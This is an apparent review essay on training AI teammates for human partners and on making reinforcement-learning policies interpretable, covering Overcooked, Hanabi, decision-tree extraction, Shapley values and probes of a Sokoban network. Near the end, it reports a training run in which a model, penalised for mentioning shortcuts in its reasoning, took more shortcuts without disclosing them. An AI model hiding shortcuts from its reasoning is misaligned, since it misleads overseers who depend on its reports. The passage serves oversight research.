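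Researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained an imitation model on each half. One model served as the machine's practice partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person during testing. Machines trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves, but had difficulty matching even the imitation model when paired with the stand-in. A machine trained with the practice partner did much better with the stand-in. It also beat the self-play machines in most kitchens when playing with real people, though by less, and only some of the differences were significant.

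Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to the machine adapting to the person's play. This worked even though the imitation model it practiced with was crude and sometimes got stuck repeating one action. But a crude model isn't always good enough. A planning program they also tested did well when it had the stand-in's exact policy, but could do much worse when it relied on the practice model, because the team got stuck.

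### Training with many partners

Recording people is slow and has to be repeated for each new task. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a method called fictitious co-play. The method trains a number of machines through self-play, saves copies of each at several stages, and then trains a new machine to do as well as possible with the whole collection. Separate training runs can produce different conventions, and the early copies play badly, so the new machine has to cope with both unfamiliar habits and a lack of skill. With new human partners, it scored significantly higher than machines trained through self-play, with a population of machines learning together, or with an imitation of human play, and people strongly preferred it.

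Every partner in that collection learned to maximise the score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. A machine trained with fictitious co-play still added onions to the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes practice partners with human-like biases such as this one.

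A designer can also deliberately search for different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested such a method, CoMeDi, with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. The players followed a variety of conventions. Of the four machines tested, only CoMeDi's beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, and the evidence for that was modest ($p = 0.045$).

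A larger collection of training partners isn't necessarily better. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes Hanabi programs trained with various rule-based partners inspired by human play. Most learned to play well only with partners they had met in training, but training with one partner produced a much more general policy. Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which partner will have this effect.

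### Partners who adapt in return

The practice partners described so far have fixed policies, whereas people change what they do in response to a teammate. Two people who meet in a corridor may both step to the same side, then both step back. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in a version of Overcooked with three recipes. Each recipe needs an ingredient from each cook, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe without talking.

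When two adaptive machines train together, they again develop private conventions. In Biswas and colleagues' tests, machines trained this way succeeded in 100% of attempts with their training partners but 18.75% with new ones. Some pairs failed even though both machines had settled on the same recipe.

NestRL instead trains machines in levels and freezes each level before the next begins:

- Level 0 consists of hand-written policies that each stick to one recipe.
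- Level 1 learns to work with level 0, so it has to adapt to whichever recipe its partner is making.
- Level 2, the machine that will work with people, learns to work with a range of level-1 partners, which adapt to what it does.

Since the lower level never changes during training, the two sides cannot invent a signal together. Biswas and colleagues prove that no private signals emerge if the hand-written policies contain none and some policy works with every partner at the level below.

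Level-1 machines mostly waited to see which recipe their partner was making, while level-2 machines learned to go first. Level-2 machines did so in about 80% of attempts, and their partners followed 84% of those times. When partners could make only some of the recipes, level-2 machines learned to pick up one ingredient and see how the partner reacted before committing to a recipe.

NestRL succeeded 82% of the time with new adaptive machine partners, compared with 63% when the same design trained only with fixed partners. Biswas and colleagues also trained the five rival designs in levels. All five improved and three outperformed NestRL, so the training regime seems to matter more than the design. In a study with 25 people, teams with NestRL delivered 79.6% of dishes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE, a rival adaptive method. Over successive attempts with the same person, success rose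 with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. The machine practised with partners that had learned to follow, so a person who also insists on going first could still be difficult.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, go further and train a machine to steer its team. They first build a pool of varied teams, with a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. Next, they train a model to estimate which of these teams the current play resembles. If $p_t(m)$ is the estimated resemblance to team $m$ and $S(m)$ is how well that team scored, the quality of the play so far is

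$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

Finally, they give the machine a bonus during training whenever $Q$ rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Play that resembles both equally has a $Q$ of 0.6. If the machine's actions shift the resemblance to 80% for the first team and 20% for the second, $Q$ rises to 0.78, and the bonus is proportional to the gain of 0.18.

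Sheng and Paleja tested the method with 30 people. Ten each played with one machine, and the other 20 formed pairs that each played with one machine. Each team tried three kitchens with the steering machine and with two machines trained for partner diversity. Teams of one person and one machine scored significantly higher with the steering machine only in a kitchen where the cooks must pass ingredients along a chain (251 points, against 217 and 174). Teams of two people and one machine did so only in a kitchen where the cooks depend on each other for supplies (479, against 435 and 423). With ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits in the other kitchens.

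The bonus rewards a team for working like teams that scored well, whether or not that way of working suits the people involved. Sheng and Paleja warn that steering could disrupt coordination between the people or put the score ahead of their preferences. For example, a machine might keep steering someone who avoids onions towards onion soup by making it the easiest dish to cook.

### What people like and what scores well

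A team's score does not fully predict whether people want the machine as a teammate. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the other-play program with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each program without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and even thought it was the better player. The only question on which they showed no preference was about mental workload, and some players found other-play undemanding because they had given up on working with it.

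One player scored 70 points over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot, but still stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Experienced players rated other-play especially poorly, while novices rated the two about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult. Other-play is also designed for partners who have themselves prepared to play with strangers, whereas people who play Hanabi commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards.

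A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), looked for features of a machine's play that predict how people will rate it. Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two machines, drawn from a set of eight, and rated each machine's teamwork on a 35-point scale that combined questions about trust, predictability and mutual understanding. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average game score. One of the machines, RandomBot, picked its moves at random from the legal ones. The table shows how strongly each feature correlated with the ratings.

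| Feature | All eight machines | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Machine's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Machine's score with others trained by the same method | not calculated | 0.23 |
| Machine's score with unrelated machines | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the machine's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often it discarded a card it could tell was playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

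When RandomBot was excluded, the variety of a machine's actions predicted ratings better than the joint score of the person and machine. The machine's score with others trained by the same method was also a slightly better predictor than the joint score. Plainly bad discards predicted ratings about as well as the joint score, and better than it when RandomBot was included. None of these correlations was strong.

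The result for variety depends on excluding RandomBot, which had the most varied play and the lowest ratings. Variety may appeal to people only when the machine is also competent. The comparison without RandomBot also covers only seven machines, which differed in many ways, so simply rewarding a machine for varied actions might not make people like it more as a teammate.

There is more direct evidence that people dislike obvious mistakes. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the machine played a card, 43% followed a card that the machine's information showed to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that if such a machine discarded a known playable card in one percentage point more of its moves, its rating would fall by 9 points. This is an extrapolation, because none of the seven machines discarded known playable cards in more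 than about 0.5% of moves.

Other-play scored best with unrelated machines but received low ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to machines trained by off-belief learning, a method that bases moves on what the cards and hints reveal instead of on conventions between partners. People can therefore like a learned teammate at least as much as one with hand-written rules, a possibility the 2021 study had left open.

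### Acting like a person

If people dislike strange behaviour, a designer might try to make the machine act as a person would. In a November 2026 paper, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues compared three ways of choosing targets in a game where a person and a machine herd three to five virtual cattle into a pen. The first is a hand-written rule, derived from how people play, that picks the animal at the smallest angle from the herder as seen from the pen. When two animals are nearly in line with the pen, the rule picks the farther one and collects the nearer on the way back. The second is a policy that learned by playing with a machine that followed this rule, and the third is a policy that learned through self-play. The same program controlled movement in all three cases.

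Sixty-two students each played with one of the machines. The researchers compared each machine's target choices and paths with recordings of human pairs, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. The hand-written rule came closest to human play. Its paths scored 0.07 higher than those of the policy that had trained with it and 0.12 higher than those of the self-play policy. In trials with five animals, its target choices scored 0.03 higher than those of the policy that had trained with it and 0.06 higher than those of the self-play policy.

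The result is not very surprising, since the rule came from observing people in this kind of task. The students' paths did not differ significantly with the type of partner, and their choices differed only in trials with five animals, where students paired with the rule chose more typically than those paired with the policy that had trained with the rule. The comparison measured how human-like each machine was, not which one helped its team finish fastest.

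Other experiments suggest that copying people is not the best way to help them. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, the imitation model was usually a better partner for the stand-in than a machine trained through self-play, but a worse one than the machine trained to work with an imitation model.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) found the same in Hanabi. Kantack's program, Cyclone, rates each possible move on twelve factors, such as the chance that a card is playable. Kantack first set the weights of these factors to match 376 of Kantack's own decisions, which produced an imitation that chose the same move 64% of the time. A second version learned the weights that scored best when playing with the imitation. It discarded more readily than the imitation, probably because it chose discards better and could spare its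 partner the decision. It was also less likely to play a card just because a hint had singled it out, since people sometimes single out cards that aren't playable. This version averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with and won a contest among seven programs. An off-belief program, the kind that people rated highly in the 2025 study, scored about 4 points less.

Hanabi restricts communication so severely that a strange move is hard to explain or correct, which may make people less forgiving than in other settings. Siu and colleagues point out that varied behaviour, which was associated with higher ratings in Hanabi, could be unwelcome on a production line, where people may want a machine to do the same thing every time. The herding trials had at most five animals, which left little room for unusual strategies. Most of these studies also paired people with a machine for less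 than two hours. Scores in the 2021 Hanabi study rose from the first set of games to the second, probably because people were adapting. A dispatcher who works with the same robot for months would have far longer to learn its conventions.

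## What it means to understand a policy and the methods that make one readable

Interpretability is how well a person can understand and predict what a machine does and why. It covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person may have some without the others. For example, a dispatcher who has worked with the same robot for months may know that it avoids the main road on cold mornings, and can then predict its behavior without knowing whether it detects ice or has a camera that fogs up.

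### Predicting, explaining and foreseeing failure

A dispatcher who wants to step in before a mistake needs to predict the robot's next action. Knowing why the robot chose an action helps the dispatcher predict what it will do when conditions change. A robot that avoids the road because of ice will use it again after a thaw, but one that avoids it because of a faulty camera may not. Knowing the robot's goal or plan lets a person prepare, such as by opening the back door before the robot gets there. To decide when to take over, the dispatcher needs to know when the robot will fail.

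A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Someone who watched the CoinRun program in its training levels could have predicted most of its moves and still been wrong about its goal. A chess player knows that a strong program is trying to win but can't predict its next move. A dispatcher may know the conditions in which the robot gets stuck without knowing how it picks a route. An experiment that tests one kind of knowledge is therefore weak evidence about the others.

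*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining a machine's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. If a robot predicts that a trip will take 5 minutes and it takes 20, the route, the delay and the optimistic prediction each need a separate explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

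*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) divides methods into intrinsically interpretable and post-hoc ones. A rule such as "take the detour if the temperature is below zero" is intrinsically interpretable because the rule a person reads is the policy the robot follows. Subtasks whose starting and stopping conditions are written in symbols can be interpretable in the same way. A neural network has no such readable text, so any explanation of it is post-hoc, which means it is added afterwards and can misdescribe the network.

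An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the action, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the robot turns away from the road on a frosty morning and its screen shows "ice detected". This explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the cause was a fogged lens. Asking dispatchers how convincing they find the message won't reveal the error, but wiping the lens and leaving the ice might. If the robot then crosses, the fog helped cause the turn and the ice alone was not enough to stop it.

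Faithfulness isn't sufficient either. A printout of every multiplication in the network would be perfectly faithful, and nobody could use it.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on measurements, such as whether the temperature is below zero, that ends in an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a neural network first and then copy it into a tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

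1. Run a policy and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the network, and each later round uses the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the whole collection, picking states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Fit a tree to the sample.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Apart from the weighting, the method is DAgger with a network in place of the human expert.

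The weighting uses the network's Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network afterwards. If $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the network straight away, the weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the most that one wrong action there can cost. At an icy kerb with a 10% risk of getting stuck, the delivery robot's detour takes 6 minutes and crossing takes 8 on average, so the weight is 2. On an open pavement, the worst steering choice might cost 0.1 minutes. If the robot has recorded 900 pavement states and 100 icy kerbs, the kerbs make up 10% of the collection but about 69% of the weighted sample. A small tree fitted to that sample will use its few tests mainly on kerbs.

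Bastani and colleagues illustrate the need for weighting with an artificial problem in which counting disagreements with the network would favour the worse policy. One policy disagrees in only a small fraction of states but earns nothing because its errors fall in critical states, while another disagrees in a large fraction and earns almost the maximum. They also prove that, with weighting, the reward lost by using an imperfect copy grows in proportion to the length of the run if the copy is accurate in the critical states. The proof doesn't cover trees because it needs a kind of loss function that tree fitting lacks, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

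VIPER's trees performed perfectly on the video game Pong, a simplified Pong, and cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. Each tree had fewer than 1,000 nodes, and VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. For Pong, the tree received a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels.

Bastani and colleagues built the trees more for mathematical proof than for human reading. In the simplified Pong, a solver checked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. It found a case where the tree would lose, which they fixed by making the paddle slightly longer. One of the cart-pole checks covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Even so, these checks cover every starting position in a range, which watching the policy run could not do.

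A person may still find such a tree hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees are explainable, because people can always look up the rules behind an action, but that people cannot work through deep trees. A balanced tree with 1,000 nodes contains about 500 rules, each about nine tests long. A dispatcher could trace one decision, but nobody could keep 500 rules in mind well enough to predict what the robot will do next week.

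*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so some of the difficulty is avoidable. A more basic limit is that the copy performs badly when a tree can only roughly approximate the network, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out. That paper proposes learning the tree directly. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to tasks with several machines.

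If the tree replaces the network as the robot's controller, people can read the actual policy. If the network still controls the robot, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and is reliable only where the two produce the same action.

### Splitting the reward and choosing the moments to show

A designer can also leave the network in charge but make its estimates easier to read. Reward decomposition applies when the reward is a sum of named parts. The machine learns a separate Q-function for each part $c$, and picks the action with the highest total:

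$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

On a dry road, crossing takes the delivery robot 2 minutes of travel plus an expected delay of 3 minutes from getting stuck, while the detour takes 6 minutes of travel with no expected delay. The robot crosses because this saves 4 minutes of travel and adds an expected delay of only 3. On an icy road, where the risk of getting stuck is 10%, the expected delay rises to 6 minutes and the robot takes the detour. A dispatcher who sees only the totals, 5 minutes against 6 on the dry road and 8 against 6 on the icy one, would not know what had changed.

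The separate estimates must all be based on the same future behaviour. If the robot learned to estimate the "stuck" part as though it would avoid every road from now on, that part would be close to zero, and the parts would no longer add up to the real total.

This explanation is faithful in that the robot does compare these sums. But it doesn't explain where the 3 minutes came from, and that estimate may be wrong. It also leaves out anything missing from the reward. For example, if the robot gets no reward for keeping a cake upright, the explanation will have no "cake" part.

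A policy summary shows people a few scenes from the machine's behaviour instead of hours of video. A common way to choose the scenes is to rate each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, then show the highest-rated states with a few seconds on either side. If the network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, this gap is the same as VIPER's weight. A summary made this way would leave out most of the open pavement and keep the icy kerbs.

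The rating relies on the machine's own estimates. If ice has raised the chance of getting stuck to 30%, crossing takes 20 minutes on average and the true gap is 14 minutes. A robot that still assumes a 5% risk will calculate a gap of 1 minute and may leave the scene out of the summary. So a summary can omit the failures that the machine does not predict. It also covers only situations that the machine has encountered.

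### Which inputs mattered

Other methods explain an action by the inputs that influenced it. A Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the machine's inputs, or features. The method adds the features one at a time and records how much the output changes when it adds a given feature. That feature's share is the average change over all possible orders.

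Suppose the robot has a temperature sensor and a camera. Its probability of taking the detour is 20% with neither input, 70% with only the temperature, 30% with only the camera image and 90% with both. Adding the temperature raises the probability by 50 percentage points if it comes first and by 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. The camera image adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15. The two values sum to 70, the full rise from 20% to 90%.

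In a sequential machine, a feature's Shapley value depends on which output the method divides among the features. A feature that decides between two equally fast routes affects the robot's behaviour but not its arrival time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* shows that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete, and Beechey and colleagues' later framework treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. Even a correct value does not explain how the machine uses a feature. The dispatcher can't tell from a score of 55 for temperature whether the robot's decision changes at 0°C or at 3°C.

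Saliency maps do something similar for images by highlighting the pixels that most affect the network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur each small patch of the image in turn and measure how much the output changes. The map shows only where the network is sensitive. If the traffic light is highlighted, a viewer will probably conclude that the robot stops because the light is red, but the robot might be responding to the pole.

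Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested such conclusions in *Exploratory not explanatory*. They found that researchers often used saliency maps to support claims that were subjective or impossible to refute. They turned claims about Atari video games into predictions, changed the relevant part of the game and observed the result. They concluded that the maps are better suited to suggesting explanations than to establishing them. The equivalent test for the traffic light is to change its colour without moving the pole.

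### Asking people to read a copy

SILVER, a method from 2025, uses Shapley values to build a readable copy of a policy, but it originally handled only small problems with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) extends it to Atari games with up to 18 actions. A network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the method calculates the Shapley values of those numbers in many states. It then sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions and finds the state closest to the border between each pair of clusters (153 pairs for 18 actions). Finally, it records the action the original policy takes in each of these border states and fits a tree or a regression to the results.

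*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the border states and fits the copy to every state the policy visits, each labelled with the action the policy took there. It still uses Shapley values to describe which features matter. It compares three kinds of copy: a decision tree, logistic regression (which scores each action and picks the highest) and linear regression (which calculates a single number and rounds it to the number of an action). The table shows each copy's score as a percentage of the original policy's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms that trained the original policies.

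| Game and original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

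Linear regression fails because the numbering of actions is arbitrary. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. Where left and right are about equally likely, a copy fitted by linear regression may average 1 and 3 and fire the main engine.

Fidelity, the share of states in which a copy and the original policy choose the same action, is a better measure of how well the copy explains the original than the copy's score. The logistic copy of the DQN lander scored almost twice as much as the original, so it was clearly acting differently. The tree copy scored far lower than the logistic copy but had higher fidelity, 78% compared with 73%. Qian and Zhao found similar mismatches between score and fidelity. A logistic copy in Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9% fidelity but performed poorly, while a tree in Road Runner outperformed its original with only 54.7%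 fidelity, so a person who used that tree to predict the original's actions would be wrong almost half the time.

Perfect fidelity can also be meaningless. Each of the A2C policies for the two Atari games took the same action in every recorded state, including more than 170,000 states in Ms. Pac-Man, so a tree with no tests copied it exactly.

Both papers tested a tree with people, Qian and Zhao with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning and Qian and colleagues with 50 participants. In each study, participants saw the tree for one Ms. Pac-Man policy and the feature values for four situations, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked how much they trusted the tree on a five-point scale. Qian and colleagues report these results only as charts. Both papers conclude that their method preserves human comprehension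 and trust, but neither study had a comparison group without the tree, so the results cannot show that the tree improved anyone's understanding.

The task is also narrow. It tests whether people can follow a tree in front of them, which is closer to following a recipe than to predicting what the original network will do or knowing its goal. The features have no meaning to a reader. In the ReShap example, the tree chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A participant can answer correctly without knowing whether a ghost is nearby.

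The ReShap study has two further problems. It prints only the first three levels of each tree, for legibility, but reports scores and fidelity for the full trees. Also, the four questions do not seem to fit the printed tree, which begins with feature 13. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, as in the earlier SILVER paper, so the participants may have been reading that paper's tree.

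Whether people can understand a tree depends at least as much on what its features mean as on its shape. Lunar Lander would have been a better test because its features are physical quantities. In the example path, the tree fires the main engine when the lander is falling faster than 0.1 units and not rotating noticeably anticlockwise.

Qian and colleagues also asked a language model to explain the Ms. Pac-Man path in terms of the game. It wrote that the machine chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs, which accurately restates the tree's path but adds nothing. An answer about dodging a ghost would have sounded more plausible, but those numbers could not have supported it.

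### Reading a plan inside a network

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the network itself. Several have done this with DRC, a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC learned by trial and error and has no explicit model of how the game works, yet it behaves as though it plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that showing DRC the opening position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%. The improvement may reflect planning or some other use of the extra computation.

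In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. For each square of the 8-by-8 board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". The probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, too few to work out a solution themselves, and they did far better than probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

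A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

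| Layer changed | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, and their results varied widely, so a few successful demonstrations would have proved little. The difference between the columns is good evidence that the network acts on these plans. In separate tests, the probes' predictions became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. During training, the network became able to benefit from extra time as the plan representations appeared.

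Researchers agree less about how the network arrives at a plan. From examples, Bush and colleagues describe it as extending several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and replacing routes that turn out to be blocked. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that the network behaves differently when the predicted box moves are changed, and saw it revise a plan. But it found no sign that the network holds several plans at the same time or has a mechanism for comparing their values, and it calls the evidence for search very limited. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies parts of the network that directly represent the tendency to move in a given direction, soon or later, and analyses the connections that extend these paths from square to square.

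A map of the robot's intended route would help a dispatcher, because it would show a mistake before the robot makes it. Such a map is unusually easy to draw in Sokoban, because the network's layout matches the board square by square and the researchers could guess in advance which concepts to look for. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but leave open whether planning occurs in machines and tasks in general.

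### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. This text can influence the action, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for the next ones. But the same network produces both the text and the action, and the text may omit factors that affect the action. Written reasoning therefore does not replace the methods above. When a model writes that it has spotted an error and changes course, this is evidence about what it writes, not about its internal computation, which the Sokoban experiments tested.

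Researchers can again check this by changing the suspected cause. Suppose a shopping agent chooses between two identical kettles, one of which has a "sponsored" label. If it buys the labelled kettle in 80 of 100 attempts, and its preference switches when the label is moved to the other kettle, the label affects its choice. If the agent cites only price and reviews in its reasoning, its explanation is plausible but omits a cause. Researchers can also edit the reasoning before the agent acts. If the agent buys the same kettle even when they change the conclusion, the reasoning had little effect on the purchase.

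Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A supervisor who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem was largely solved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

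The same risk would arise if developers rewarded explanations that people like, because this would favour plausible text whether or not it is faithful. Written reasoning is still useful for finding problems, since a supervisor can investigate any shortcut the model describes. If the model doesn't describe one, that is much weaker evidence that it didn't take one, so someone who supervises a coding agent should also check which files it changed and rerun the tests.

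## Whether explanations make human-machine teams perform better

The argument for explaining a machine to its teammates depends on three steps. The explanation helps a person understand the machine better, this understanding leads them to rely on it or coordinate with it more sensibly, and the team then gets better results. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a dispatcher may misread a message about ice, understand it but be unable to act on it, or act on it without saving any time.

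Reading explanations also takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dispatcher spends 0.2 minutes reading an explanation before each crossing, and that in one crossing out of 20 the explanation leads to a better decision that saves 6 minutes. The explanations save an average of 0.3 minutes per crossing, or 0.1 after subtracting the reading time. A more experienced dispatcher would have made half of those better decisions anyway, so the explanations would save only 0.15 minutes per crossing. That is less than the 0.2 minutes spent reading, so they would slow the team down.

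### Measuring what a person understands

Researchers often measure understanding as situation awareness, a person's internal picture of what is going on around them. It has three levels: perceiving the current state of the world, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The dispatcher, for example, might see that the robot has stopped at a kerb, know that it stops there when it detects ice, and expect it to turn towards the footbridge. In the standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter pauses a simulation at a random moment, hides the display and asks factual questions.

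Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used this test in the first of two studies set in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks. A person and a machine had to put up a four-level house with 89 parts. The machine could gather materials and craft some items, which it left in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The machine's policy was a set of small hand-written decision trees. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and another used that inference to choose the machine's next action.

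The first study had 48 participants, who watched the game instead of playing it. Each saw about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions, with a pause for questions every two minutes. One condition had no explanation, another had a status line naming the machine's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third showed the decision trees with the active branches highlighted. In all three, participants could see the game from the machine's point of view.

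Explanations did not significantly affect perception, presumably because the two views of the game already showed what was happening. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, but trees helped more than status lines. Only trees significantly improved projection. The researchers tested projection by asking what the machine would do next, what it would do if conditions were different, and what conditions would produce a desired action.

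This is good evidence for the first step of the chain, with two reservations. Some comprehension questions were about which features the policy uses, and the tree displays exactly those features, so part of the gain may only show that participants read the answers off the tree. Participants also didn't have to build a house while they were reading.

### Building the house

In the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house themselves. Each first built it alone, then three times with the machine, once under each condition, in random order. The researchers told them they would work with three different machines, but the machine used the same policy every time. The main measure was how long the team took to finish.

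Paleja and colleagues found two clusters in how long people took to build alone, and called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly faster with status lines than with trees or no explanation, but were not significantly faster with trees than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without.

The split between novices and experts came from the data, which weakens these results because researchers who can choose how to divide participants after collecting the data have more chances to find a difference. The argument isn't circular, since the clusters came from the solo builds and not the team results. But the groups are small, and the test result for experts corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, close to the usual limit of 0.05. "Novice" is also relative, since everyone knew the game well enough to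 pass a tutorial.

All participants saw explanations of the machine's choice of action, and half also saw explanations of its inference about what they were doing. Experts who saw both kinds took significantly longer than experts who saw only the first, as one would expect if reading the explanations slowed them down. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the machine already behaved roughly as experts expected, so the experts learned little of use from an accurate description of its policy.

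Participants as a whole rated the machine with trees as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the machine without explanations, even though the trees did not help anyone build significantly faster. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would have chosen the trees for everyone.

Spectators understood the policy best with trees in the first study, but builders were no faster with them in the second. Either understanding the policy did not help people build, or the builders were too busy to gain the understanding that the spectators had. The studies don't show which, because they measured understanding and speed in different people. The researchers separated the two because stopping builders to ask questions would have disrupted their work.

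### Seeing a policy and changing it

An explanation may be more useful to someone who can change what it describes. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 people in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more points and were easier to make together.

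Ten people played with each of five versions of the machine:

- The person could see the machine's decision tree after each round and edit it.
- The machine retrained itself for five minutes after each round, using a model of the person's play, and the person saw the resulting tree.
- The person could see the tree, which never changed.
- The machine used that same unchanging tree, but the person could not see it.
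- The machine used an unreadable neural network trained by fictitious co-play, that is, with a varied collection of partners.

The third and fourth versions differ only in whether the person sees the tree, and seeing it brought no measurable benefit. However, the trees had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, so anyone could learn the policy by playing beside it for a minute. This makes the comparison a weak test of whether explanations help with complicated policies.

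In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the decision tree scored higher than people who could only look at it, and they improved from the first round to the last. Teams whose machine retrained itself also improved, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a policy that changed. In the kitchen with the barrier, teams did not improve significantly over the rounds with any version. People who already knew how decision trees work improved more in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Opinions of the editing screen varied widely.

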